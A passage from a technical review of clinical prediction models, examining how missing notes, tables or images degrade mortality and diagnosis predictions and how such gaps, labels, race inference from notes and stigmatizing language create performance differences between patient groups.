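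| Sources at test time | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and notes | 0.879 | 0.559 | 0.529 |
| Tables only | 0.859 | 0.520 | 0.459 |
| Notes only | 0.818 | 0.451 | 0.464 |

F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), calculated at a single cut-off. Losing the notes reduced AUROC by 0.02 and AUPRC by 0.04, while losing the tables reduced AUROC by 0.06 and AUPRC by 0.11.

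These losses are probably smaller than a hospital would see. For each scenario, the researchers chose a version of the model by its validation score with that source missing, whereas a hospital would run a single version for all its patients. The placeholder for notes added little to the tables. A model that used only tables, UTDE, had a slightly higher AUROC (0.862) and a slightly lower AUPRC (0.510).

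In the older MIMIC-III, notes alone gave better predictions than tables alone, with an AUPRC of 0.585 versus 0.503. The order was reversed in MIMIC-IV, probably because MIMIC-III includes notes by nurses and doctors. How much a model's performance drops without notes therefore depends on which notes the hospital's model uses, and a result based on radiology reports may understate the drop from losing progress notes.

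AUROC can stay almost constant while AUPRC falls sharply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and a model ranks all of them above the 900 survivors. Both measures then equal 1. If 20 survivors move to the top of the list, AUROC drops only to 0.98, because the model still ranks most survivors below every patient who died. AUPRC drops to 0.65, because the first 20 patients the hospital would flag are now survivors. For a hospital that can follow up only a few alerts, AUPRC better reflects what staff would notice.

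In *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested models after removing sources from the training data. They used time series and notes from 25,172 MIMIC-III patients, 56% of whom already lacked one of the two. They raised this share to 75% and then 90%, and also hid half of the outcome labels. RedCore is a model that reconstructs a missing source from the available one. As the share rose from 56% to 90%, its AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.910 and its AUPRC fell from 0.672 to 0.624.

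This experiment measures how well models learn from incomplete records, not what happens when a source becomes unavailable during patient care. The test set stayed the same throughout, and 3,068 of its 5,556 patients lacked a source. Most training patients with incomplete records lacked notes, while most test patients with incomplete records lacked time series.

RedCore was designed to handle missing sources, but it lost more AUPRC (0.048) than MIPM (0.013), which was designed for irregularly timed data. RedCore may have had too few patients with complete data to learn how the two sources relate. Li and colleagues' new model lost about 0.012, similar to MIPM.

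### Large losses for single diagnoses

Hooman and colleagues trained their model only on patients with tables, notes and X-rays, then switched off pathways during testing without retraining it. They used 6,677 ICU stays to predict death and 11,230 to identify 25 diagnoses, and set aside a fifth of each for testing.

| Sources | Death, AUROC | 25 diagnoses, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, notes and X-rays | 0.80 | 0.78 |
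| Tables and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Tables and X-rays | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Tables only | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| X-rays only | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Oddly, tables alone predicted death better than tables with notes or tables with X-rays. The explanation depends on how the researchers obtained the single-source figures, which they describe in two conflicting ways. According to the methods section, each single source was "assessed independently" and the researchers never hid the tables, which suggests that they trained separate models. The results caption instead describes one model trained on all three sources, with some hidden at test time.

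The drops from 0.80 to 0.74 and 0.70 are masking results, but the tables-only figure of 0.76 may come from a separate model. If it does, a hospital without X-rays or notes might do better to switch to that model than to run the fusion model with parts missing. If it comes from the fusion model, adding notes to the tables made the ranking slightly worse, although the 0.02 difference is no larger than the variation the researchers report for each figure.

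The effect of a missing source also varies widely between diagnoses, which the averages don't show. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.12 without notes, but only to 0.60 without X-rays. About 7% of patients had this diagnosis, so flagging every patient would give an F1 of 0.13, and by this measure the model without notes was no more useful. However, F1 depends on the cut-off, and some of the drop could come from risks that shifted below it, as in the zero-filling example, while the ranking of patients stayed partly intact.

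Removing notes changed F1 much less for other diagnoses. F1 for essential hypertension was 0.61 with or without notes, and the average for four metabolic conditions fell only from 0.52 to 0.51. X-rays mattered most for lung conditions. F1 for respiratory failure dropped from 0.63 to 0.51 without X-rays, but only to 0.62 without notes.

Hooman and colleagues suggest that the stroke result reflects a shortcut, in which the model relies on certain keywords in the notes. A simpler explanation is that the notes contain the diagnosis. The researchers used notes from the whole stay but left out discharge summaries, which leaves only radiology reports in MIMIC-IV. A report on a brain scan may name the stroke, while chest X-rays do not show the brain. Reading the diagnosis from such a report is reasonable when the task is to classify a finished stay, but it leaves the model with little evidence of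 stroke when the report is missing.

### Fused models compared with tables alone

If a source is often missing, a combined model may be no better than one that never uses that source. Yin and colleagues tested this with CareBench, their benchmark for tables and chest X-rays. It compares two models that use only tables, one that uses only X-rays, and 14 that combine them. Eight of the 14 are designed to handle missing sources. For the other six, the researchers replaced missing X-ray features with zeros.

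Each model had three tasks: identifying 25 diagnoses, predicting death in hospital, and predicting the remaining length of stay. The researchers ran the comparison on the 7,149 stays with both sources, and again on all 26,947 stays, most of which lacked an X-ray.

On the complete stays, the better of the two table-only models had an AUPRC of 0.451 for death, and the best fusion model reached 0.481. Four of the 14 fusion models were significantly better than that table-only model. On all 26,947 stays, including incomplete ones, a table-only Transformer had an AUPRC of 0.504. Eleven of the 14 fusion models scored lower, and only one, InfoReg, was significantly better, at 0.511. No fusion model matched the Transformer's F1 of 0.679.

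Ten of the fusion models had a higher AUROC for predicting death than the Transformer's 0.867, but by at most 0.007, and none of the differences was significant. Scores from the two cohorts are not comparable, because the larger cohort contains different patients and more training data. For example, the Transformer's AUROC was 0.821 on the complete stays, although it never used X-rays.

Yin and colleagues conclude that models need special designs to benefit from incomplete data, but their results for predicting death give this only mixed support. Six of the eight models designed for missing sources had a lower AUPRC than the table-only Transformer. The model with the highest AUPRC, InfoReg, was designed for complete data and received zeros in place of missing X-rays.

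The researchers also tested the six best models for identifying diagnoses while raising the share of patients without an X-ray from 0% to 80%. Performance fell as more X-rays were missing, but it fell noticeably more slowly for InfoReg and another model, AUG, than for DrFuse and M3Care, which were designed for missing sources. The pattern was similar for individual conditions, including heart failure and chronic lung disease.

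Losing X-rays may hurt predictions less than losing notes. A single image adds little to 48 hours of measurements for predicting death, and many patients never needed one. CareBench therefore shows that fusion can fail to help when a source is often missing, but not how often this would happen with notes. On the complete stays, every fusion model also had larger AUPRC gaps between racial groups than the table-only Transformer.

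### Zeroed values and an absent branch

Two ways of removing the same source can have similar effects on ranking but very different effects on the predicted risks. The clearest example again comes from data without notes. Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026), in *Actionwave*, combined waveforms from operating-room monitors, such as continuous blood pressure, with data from the patient's record. Their models predict seven events during surgery, including low blood pressure and a drop in oxygen levels, 5 or 15 minutes ahead.

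The researchers took 1,875 trained models covering five fusion methods and disrupted their inputs in five ways, without retraining. They tested two ways of removing the record data. The first set every value to zero but kept the mask columns, which show which values staff had recorded. The second removed the whole branch of the model that handles the record, including the masks.

For weighted late fusion, AUROC was 0.672 with all inputs. Zeroing the values reduced it by 0.084, and removing the branch reduced it by 0.076. But the Brier score was 0.045 with the values zeroed and 0.173 with the branch removed. A hospital that checked only AUROC would conclude that the two methods were about equally harmful, even though removing the branch produced far less accurate risk estimates.

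The 0.045 was slightly better than the model's Brier score with the record data intact, despite the worse ranking. This can happen when an outcome is rare. If 5% of patients have an outcome and a model gives everyone a risk of 5%, it cannot rank them, yet its Brier score is 0.048. Giving everyone a risk of 40% would produce a score of 0.17. The zeroed values may have pushed most predictions down toward the low actual rates, while the absent branch probably left many much too high. The model's scores come from validation data, and the size of the effect would differ in other models.

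The fusion method also mattered. One version used cross-attention, with the record data selecting which parts of the waveform to use. Removing the waveform branch reduced its AUROC by 0.144, from 0.642 to 0.498, which is no better than chance, even though the record data were still complete and a model trained on them alone reached 0.648. Most of the information from the record apparently reached the prediction only through the waveform. Zeroing the waveform values while keeping their masks reduced AUROC by only 0.037.

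Peng and colleagues also tested models trained on naturally incomplete waveforms. When they removed half of the sensor channels at test time, AUROC fell from 0.619 to 0.583, so training on data with the usual gaps did not fully protect the models against additional ones. A model trained at a hospital where notes are sometimes late may also perform poorly when a software failure removes them all.

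### Source imbalance

Training can cause part of the damage from a missing source. One information-rich source can dominate training, so that the model learns little from the others, a tendency called source imbalance. If the dominant source is later missing, the model has to rely on parts that were poorly trained.

Joint training can produce an accurate overall model with a weak note encoder. The software compares the predicted risk *p* with the actual outcome *y* and, with the usual training objective, adjusts each encoder in proportion to the error, *p* − *y*. Suppose a patient died and the model's first prediction is 0.5, an error of 0.5. If tables are easier to learn from than notes, the table encoder may soon raise the prediction to 0.9. The error is then only 0.1, so this patient's record changes the note encoder by a fifth as much as before, even if that encoder has learned almost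 nothing.

Missing data make the imbalance worse. In CareBench, every patient has up to 48 hourly rows of measurements, but only 27% have an X-ray, and the model uses one image for each. The X-ray encoder therefore has far fewer examples to learn from. InfoReg slows learning from the richer source early in training, and AUG gives the weaker source extra training. These two methods had the best average ranks of the 17 models across the 25 diagnoses on complete stays, and Yin and colleagues cite their success as evidence that the imbalance matters.

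This evidence is indirect, and the margins are small. InfoReg had an average AUPRC of 0.495 and AUG had 0.493, but DrFuse, which does not target imbalance, also reached 0.493. Simply joining the two embeddings gave 0.489.

A combined model can also rely mainly on the notes, and the stroke result of Hooman and colleagues may be an example. In CareBench, a model with only tables had an AUPRC of 0.486 for acute cerebrovascular disease. The tables in both studies include the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how responsive a patient is, so they contain some information about strokes. With the notes hidden, the routing model seems to have made little use of that information. The two studies used different patients and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

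Conduction disorders (faults in the heart's electrical system) show a similar pattern. X-rays alone identified them well in CareBench, with an AUPRC of 0.648, probably because pacemaker wires are visible on the image. But in the routing model, hiding the notes cut F1 from 0.57 to 0.29, even though the X-rays were still available. Radiology reports also mention pacemakers, and the model may have learned to rely on the text instead of the image to detect them.

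A more direct test compares a fusion model that has lost a source with a model trained only on the remaining source. Peng and colleagues' results allow this comparison for weighted late fusion. Without the record branch, the fusion model had an AUROC of 0.596, compared with 0.615 for a model trained on waveforms alone. Without the waveform branch, its AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.648 for a model trained on record data alone. The shortfall was larger when only waveforms, the less informative source, remained, as expected from source imbalance.

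## Why the same model serves some patient groups worse

Even when every data source is available, a model can miss a larger share of the patients who need care in one group than in another. Some of the causes affect any model trained on hospital records, and clinical notes add others.

### Measuring the gaps

The **sensitivity gap** is the difference in sensitivity between groups. If a model flags 80% of the patients who later die in one group and 60% in another, the gap is 20 percentage points. The **false positive gap** and the **calibration gap** are the equivalent differences in false positive rate and calibration error (ECE). The calibration gap can be zero even when the model's errors differ greatly between groups. For example, a model that overestimates risk by 5 percentage points in one group and underestimates it by 5 in another has an ECE of 0.05 in both.

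With more than two groups, researchers need a way to summarize the differences. Yin and colleagues subtract the worst group's result from the best group's. Others average the differences between all pairs of groups, or divide one group's rate by another's. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* divides miss rates (100% minus sensitivity) and treats ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as acceptable. Ratios and differences can lead to opposite conclusions. Miss rates of 2% and 4% fail the ratio test, while rates of 40% and 48% pass it despite a larger gap (8 percentage points rather than 2).

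The range from 0.80 to 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law, which compares how often groups receive a favorable decision. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of 112,077 patients who had colorectal cancer surgery. All four of its readmission models had significantly different miss rates and false positive rates across racial groups. Yet the models were fair to Black patients relative to white patients under the four-fifths rule, which is based on how often a model flags each group, not how often it is wrong.

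### Few training examples

Training usually minimizes the average error over all patients, so a small group has little influence on the model. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used data from 33,721 ICU patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 71% were white and 2% (670 patients) were Asian. Reducing the error rate for white patients by 1 percentage point would lower the overall error rate by 0.7 points, while a 10-point reduction for Asian patients would lower the overall rate by only 0.2 points. About 10% of the cohort died in the ICU. If Asian patients died at the same rate, the model had fewer than 70 deaths in that group to learn from.

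Collecting more data from a patient group does not always make a model more accurate for that group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on tables from 1,000 patients at each of 12 US hospitals, then added data from other hospitals. At one hospital, adding any other hospital's data made predictions more accurate overall and for white and Black patients, but generally less accurate for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". A group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with the model's accuracy for that group. Choosing hospitals whose patients resembled the target group did not reliably help either.

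Noise may explain part of this result. Tan and colleagues tested each model on 400 patients, so a group that made up 10% of them had only 40, and each additional error lowered its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. But new data can also make a model worse. For example, if the second hospital orders tests for different reasons, the model learns patterns from its patients that don't hold at the first.

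### Labels that record care instead of illness

A model learns to predict its outcome label, which may record the care a patient received rather than how ill they were. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, cite health systems that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health when selecting patients for extra support. These systems were far less likely to refer Black patients than similar white patients. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one sees specialists easily and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as less in need.

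Diagnosis codes have a similar weakness, because people with poor access to care are more likely to lack a code for a condition they have. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have diabetes, and the hospital has coded 90 in the first group and 70 in the second. A model that correctly flags all 200 will appear to have 10 false positives in the first group and 30 in the second when it is scored against the codes. A developer who tries to remove the extra apparent false positives will make the model miss more people with diabetes in the second group.

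Testing the model against the same labels will not reveal this bias. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that detecting it requires knowing how it arose, and the data do not contain that information. CareBench takes its 25 diagnoses from billing codes, so its comparisons between racial groups measure how well predictions match the hospital's coding. Death is a safer label, although a label of in-hospital death leaves out patients who die soon after discharge.

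### Different outcome rates and one alert threshold

Gaps can also appear when the labels are correct and the model is well calibrated. In an invented example with two groups of 100 patients, the outcome occurs in 30% of group A and 15% of group B. The model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, and the hospital flags those at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60% (flagged) | 40 patients, 24 with the outcome | 10 patients, 6 with the outcome |
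| Risk of 10% (not flagged) | 60 patients, 6 with the outcome | 90 patients, 9 with the outcome |
| Sensitivity | 80% (24 of 30) | 40% (6 of 15) |
| False positive rate | 23% (16 of 70) | 5% (4 of 85) |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the model flags 80% of the patients with the outcome in group A and only 40% in group B. Fewer patients in group B have a high predicted risk, so a larger share of that group's outcomes occurs among patients below the threshold.

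The hospital could raise sensitivity in group B to 80% by also flagging 60 of the group's 90 low-risk patients, chosen at random, but this would raise the group's false positive rate to 68%. If a developer instead changed the predictions so that both groups had group A's sensitivity and false positive rate, an alert would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups. In group A, 60% of flagged patients would have the outcome, compared with 38% in group B.

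This conflict is not specific to the example. Let π be a group's outcome rate, *m*₁ the average predicted risk of its patients who have the outcome, and *m*₀ the average for those who do not. If the model is calibrated, its average prediction equals the outcome rate:

π*m*₁ + (1 − π)*m*₀ = π, so *m*₀ / (1 − *m*₁) = π / (1 − π)

If sensitivity and the false positive rate were the same in both groups at every threshold, *m*₁ and *m*₀ would also be the same. The left side of the second equation would then be equal for both groups, but the right side differs whenever their outcome rates differ. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *m*₁ is 1 and *m*₀ is 0, and the first equation holds for any outcome rate. When outcome rates differ, a calibrated but imperfect model can match sensitivity and the false positive rate across groups at a single threshold by coincidence, but not at every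 threshold.

Real models are also often miscalibrated. Tan and colleagues compared the share of each group that a model flagged with the share that had the outcome, and found that accuracy was lower where the two differed more. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model flags 30% of a group and only 10% have the outcome, at least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Still, the result suggests that developers should check whether a model predicts the right number of outcomes in each group before they collect more data.

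### Measurements that mean different things

The same value in a record can indicate different levels of risk in different groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can read too high in patients with darker skin. If a device reads 3 points too high for some patients, a recorded saturation of 93% means a true saturation of 90%. A model trained mostly on other patients will underestimate their risk.

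Missing information can also mean different things for different patients. A record with no mention of wheezing is reassuring for a child who sees a doctor regularly, but it is weak evidence about the health of a child who rarely does. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes an asthma model whose error rate, averaged over children with and without the condition, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the others. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others, which may explain part of the difference.

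When the same inputs indicate different risks in two groups, a model that isn't given a patient's group learns a compromise that can be wrong for both. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership as an input produced calibrated predictions for every group. Using race this way is controversial, and *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* notes mounting evidence that it may create or worsen health inequalities.

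### How notes reveal race

A model that uses notes as well as tables can still infer a patient's race when the tables omit it. Adam and colleagues collected nursing notes for 28,032 patients in Boston and 29,807 at Columbia University's medical center in New York. They deleted words that state a patient's race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and trained models to predict from the remaining text whether each patient was Black or white. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When they also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUROC was still 0.73.

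Some words, such as "sickle" and "asthma", predict a patient's race because they refer to conditions that are more common in Black patients. But "pale", "reddened" and "bruising" strongly predicted that a patient was white, and there is no clinical reason for bruises to be rarer in Black patients. Nurses may be overlooking these signs on darker skin. If so, a note that doesn't mention bruising is weaker evidence that a Black patient has none than it is for a white patient. Notes also differed in social details, mentioning a husband for 64% of married white women in Boston and 50% of married Black women there.

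Doctors could not reliably identify race from the same kind of text. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians, who guessed correctly 54% of the time. This suggests that a doctor reviewing the model's inputs would not notice that they reveal race. It does not prove that the model was better than the physicians at identifying race from those notes, because the researchers chose four that it classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two it was unsure about.

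To see whether this could affect care, the researchers simulated a biased treatment decision. They took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, randomly assigned half of them an invented condition, and assigned treatment more often to white patients with the condition than to Black patients with it. They then trained a model to predict treatment from the condition and the redacted notes. When treatment rates in the training data differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by 3 points, and when the rates differed by 30 points, the recommendations differed by nearly 10. The model reproduced only part of the bias, probably because it could not identify race perfectly.

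LLMs also retain information about race. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B hospital notes without the race field from the tables, then trained simple classifiers to predict race from the model's internal numerical states. With five equally common racial groups, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Classifiers that used the average state over the whole prompt were right about 32–35% of the time in most tests, compared with about 23% for those that used only the final state. Telling the model to be neutral about demographics made little difference. Notes can state a patient's race outright, so this result, unlike the earlier redaction experiment, does not separate subtle clues from explicit ones. It still matters for fusion models, because some represent notes with the same kind of average.

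Liu and colleagues found similar clues in summaries written by clinicians, from which another classifier identified race 30% of the time. An encoder can also learn associations with race during pretraining, before a developer trains it to predict risk, according to *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026). The widely used ClinicalBERT learned to predict hidden words in MIMIC-III notes during this stage.

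The length of the notes may matter too. Patients who rarely see a doctor probably have little text in their records, and many models process only part of very long notes. Liu and colleagues, for example, cut each prompt to 1,024 tokens.

A model's ability to infer race is not harmful in itself, and it may help the model make calibrated predictions if the same inputs indicate different risks in different groups. The danger is greatest when the label reflects unequal care, because the model can then learn to continue the inequality.

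### Stigmatizing language

Notes also record how clinicians feel about their patients. In the Columbia notes, the word "demanding" appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. In the Boston notes, "very difficult" appeared for 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of white patients. The Boston difference is harder to interpret because a nurse might use the phrase to describe a patient or a vein that is hard to find.

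*Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients had higher odds than white patients of having stigmatizing language in their notes, but also 19% higher odds of having language that respected their preferences or autonomy. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that clinicians can copy stigmatizing descriptions from one note to the next, so a single remark may appear many times in the text a model receives.

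In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how such language affects LLMs. They wrote descriptions of patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then made versions with up to 21 stigmatizing phrases. For example, a patient who still has severe pain in the neutral description might be "insisting" on it in the stigmatizing version. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Nine LLMs available in early 2026 then chose between treatments of different intensity.

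All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language, and even a single sentence of it shifted their decisions. Expressions of doubt about the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. Stigmatizing language affected decisions much more than changes to the patient's name, age, gender or race did. A test that only changes the stated race could therefore miss much of the bias that notes introduce.

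Some pairs of descriptions differed in content as well as tone, so part of the effect may come from missing facts. One neutral version included the number of pain crises per year and the fact that they typically require opioids, while its counterpart described the patient as narcotic dependent and a frequent visitor to the emergency department. The scoring also assumed that more intensive care was better. Choosing a treatment is also different from estimating risk. If a risk model learns that patients described as "noncompliant" often return to hospital, it will predict a higher risk for patients described that way.

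### What adding a source does to the gaps

A second data source could narrow gaps between patient groups by supplying information that one group's tables lack, or widen them by adding biases. In CareBench, all 14 fusion models had a larger AUPRC gap between racial groups than the table-only Transformer when identifying diagnoses. Yin and colleagues found that four of the 14, including InfoReg and DrFuse, also had larger gaps in sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration.

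In nearly all models, including the Transformer, the sensitivity gap was larger than the false positive gap. Yin and colleagues conclude that the main problem is failure to detect illness in some groups. But sensitivity gaps tend to be larger anyway when an outcome is uncommon, because fewer patients contribute to the sensitivity estimates, which makes them noisier, and because false positive rates are often too low to differ much.

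Subtracting the worst result from the best also exaggerates differences between small groups. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 60% in each of five groups, and each group has 20 test patients with the outcome. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 25 percentage points between the best and worst groups.

The agreement among 14 fusion models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 14 were tested on the same patients and compared with the same Transformer. If the Transformer's gap between groups was small by chance, all 14 comparisons would be affected. The gap can also grow without making any group worse off. If fusion raised AUPRC from 0.50 to 0.56 in one group and from 0.40 to 0.42 in another, the gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.14. The results come from a single hospital and cover only race, and they may not apply to clinical notes.

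The FAME study by Hooman and colleagues compares a model that used only tables with one that also used notes and gave each source equal weight. The table below shows two kinds of gap for each model, averaged over age, ethnicity and insurance. The equalized-odds gap combines differences in sensitivity and false positive rate. The error disparity index reflects how far each group's error rate is from the overall error rate. Lower is better for both.

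| Outcome | Equalized-odds gap, tables only | Equalized-odds gap, fusion | Error disparity, tables only | Error disparity, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | 5.20% | 6.91% | 2.08% | 1.39% |
| Long stay | 4.24% | 3.97% | 1.34% | 0.34% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 8.23% | 6.93% | 4.72% | 3.11% |

Fusion reduced the error disparity for all three outcomes but increased the equalized-odds gap for death. This can happen because deaths are rare, so the overall error rate depends mostly on survivors and is a poor measure of how many deaths a model misses in each group.

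The improvements for the other two outcomes are less convincing. A version of the model predicted long stays with an AUROC of 1.00 from the first 24 hours of data, which suggests information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs. The ventilation label applied to 90% of patients, partly because it counted oxygen therapy. The fusion model also received demographic data that the table-only model did not, so some of the changes may not come from the notes.

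In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also added text to tables. Radiology reports raised the AUROC for death in hospital from 0.878 to 0.894, and the researchers concluded that additional sources did not introduce more bias. This is compatible with the larger gaps in CareBench, because they measured fairness with ratios between the lowest and highest groups, included patients who lacked some sources, and did not predict diagnoses. Together, the three studies suggest that the effect of fusion depends on the outcome and the fairness measure, and they give no reason to expect that adding notes alone will narrow gaps.

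### Whether a gap means unfair treatment

Pfohl and colleagues argue that unequal performance is an unreliable sign of unfairness. Sensitivity and AUROC depend on the mix of patients as well as on the model. Even a model that makes the best possible prediction for every patient from the available inputs will separate patients less well in a group with more borderline cases. Groups often differ in this way because social conditions affect their health. Making performance equal could then require worse predictions for one of the groups.

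They propose checking how much of a gap comes from the mix of patients. The evaluator gives more weight to some patients in the whole population so that it resembles the group in a chosen respect, such as predicted risk. The evaluator then calculates:

*T* = performance in the group − performance in the weighted population

If *T* is close to zero, the difference in mix accounts for the gap. In the invented example above, suppose the evaluator weights group A so that 10% of its patients have a predicted risk of 60%, as in group B. Sensitivity in group A then drops from 80% to 40%, the same as in group B, so the entire gap comes from the distribution of risk.

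This argument assumes that labels are correct, that the patients studied represent those the model will serve, and that more accurate predictions lead to fairer care. These assumptions often fail in hospital data. Labels based on costs or incomplete diagnosis codes violate the first, and a cohort limited to patients with complete data can violate the second. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the check can overlook a poorly trained model. If a model performs badly for a group because its training data included few similar patients, matching the groups on their inputs can make the gap disappear even though better training would have helped. They tested their methods on simulated data and on US census data about income and health insurance, not on clinical records.

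A gap can matter to a hospital even if the mix of patients fully explains it. In the example, 9 of the 15 patients with the outcome in group B receive no alert. A calibrated model's estimates are right on average for patients with the same score, but the score may still be based on too little information. If group B's records contain little because its patients have trouble getting appointments, even the best prediction from those records may be poor, and a better source of data would help more than a different threshold. A raw gap is a reason to examine each group's labels, calibration and records before deciding what to change.

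### Overlapping groups and groups defined by diagnosis

Comparing patient groups by one attribute at a time can hide large differences in a model's performance. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men have the outcome. If the model's sensitivity is 60% for Black women and white men, and 80% for Black men and white women, it averages 70% for each race and each sex. Comparing by race or by sex alone shows no gap, although the model misses twice as many Black women as Black men.

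Testing a model on combinations of attributes quickly leaves few patients in each group. In the FAME cohort, 2% of patients were Asian and 8.6% had Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. If these attributes were unrelated, about 58 of the 33,721 patients would have both, and about 6 of them would have died in the ICU. A test set containing a fifth of the cohort would probably include only one of those deaths. Runquist (2026) notes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that research has also concentrated on bias against Black patients, with gaps in the evidence for other groups.

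Differences between racial and ethnic groups can also depend on diagnosis. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* found acceptable ratios of miss rates across these groups overall, but the pattern differed by type of heart failure. Among patients whose hearts still pumped out a normal share of their blood with each beat, the miss rate for Black patients was 0.78 times that of white patients, meaning the model missed white patients more often. Among those whose hearts pumped out less than normal, the miss rate for Hispanic patients was 1.22 times that of white patients, which is within the study's acceptable range.

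A diagnosis can also put patients at a disadvantage regardless of race. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, stigmatizing language reduced treatment intensity most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease. Fibromyalgia causes widespread pain but has no laboratory test that confirms it, so a model has little evidence besides the notes. A hospital that compares results only by race and sex would not see whether its model serves these patients worse.

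## How a missing source turns into a gap between groups

A model can be equally accurate for two patient groups when their records contain the same sources, but still miss more patients in one group because that group's records lack notes more often.

### Splitting sensitivity by availability pattern

For a group *g*, sensitivity is a weighted average over the availability patterns δ:

sensitivity(*g*) = Σ P(δ | *g*, outcome) × sensitivity(*g*, δ)

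P(δ | *g*, outcome) is the share of the group's patients with the outcome who have pattern δ, and sensitivity(*g*, δ) is the share of those patients whom the model flags. The equation holds regardless of why a source is missing.

In an invented example, a model flags 80% of patients with the outcome who have a note and 55% of those who don't. These rates are the same in groups A and B, but 90% of patients with the outcome have a note in group A, compared with 60% in group B.

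- **Group A:** 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.775
- **Group B:** 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70

Out of every 1,000 patients with the outcome in each group, the model misses 225 in group A and 300 in group B, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap exists even though the model works as well for group A as for group B, both among patients with notes and among those without.

Here the gap between groups equals the difference in note availability (30 points) multiplied by the drop in sensitivity when a note is missing (25 points). A hospital can therefore narrow the gap without obtaining more notes, by handling missing ones better. If this raised sensitivity for patients without notes from 55% to 65%, the gap would shrink from 7.5 to 4.5 points.

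The model could even be more sensitive for group B than for group A under both patterns and still miss a larger share of group B's patients. With sensitivities of 82% and 57%, group B's overall sensitivity would be 72%, still below group A's 77.5%. The gap can also reverse if a model has learned to associate a missing report with higher risk, as it could from the data of Jandoubi and Akhloufi. It may then flag more of the patients without reports, probably with more false alarms.

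The weights must come from patients who have the outcome, because the share of them with a given data source can differ greatly from the share among all patients. In Liang and colleagues' cohort, 65% of all patients had a discharge summary, but the published rates imply that about 84% of those who later entered an ICU had one. A hospital that counted notes across all its patients could misjudge how much missing notes contribute to a gap between groups.

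### Less informative notes

Group B's notes might also be less useful when they exist. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) found that documentation for non-English-speaking patients had fewer proper nouns, shorter words and a lower reading level than that for English-speaking patients. Clinicians may have simplified their language or recorded less detail. Simpler text is not necessarily worse for predicting risk, so this is only indirect evidence that the notes are less useful.

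If the model flags 72% of group B's patients with notes instead of 80%, the group's sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.652. The gap grows to 12.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the availability of notes and 4.8 from their content.

This split depends on the order of the calculation, and it gives the gap that would remain if the hospital improved the content first. If the hospital instead raised availability in group B to 90% without improving the notes, the gap would shrink by only 5.1 points, because the added notes would be the less informative kind. The other 7.2 points would remain until the content improved.

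### When notes are missing for everyone

If the note feed fails for the whole hospital, sensitivity falls to 55% in both groups and the gap disappears.

| Situation | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for 90% of A and 60% of B | 77.5% | 70.0% | 7.5 |
| Same availability, less informative notes in B | 77.5% | 65.2% | 12.3 |
| No notes for anyone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 |

The outage doubles the number of patients the model misses in group A, from 225 to 450 per 1,000, and raises the number in group B to 450 as well. A gap of zero between the groups therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, and a dashboard that tracked only the gap would show this outage as an improvement.

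An outage can also create a gap between groups. If group B's tables are less complete too, the model's sensitivity without notes might be 55% in group A but 50% in group B, a gap of 5 percentage points.

Groups defined by diagnosis are especially likely to differ in how much a model's performance drops when a source is missing. When Hooman and colleagues hid notes from every patient, F1, a rough guide to sensitivity, fell from 0.49 to 0.33 for liver disease but only from 0.67 to 0.65 for fluid and electrolyte disorders.

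### What tests on complete records leave out

A test on a complete-case cohort does not account for availability. In the example with less informative notes, it would give sensitivities of 80% and 72%, a gap of 8 points instead of 12.3. If the notes were equally informative, it would show no gap.

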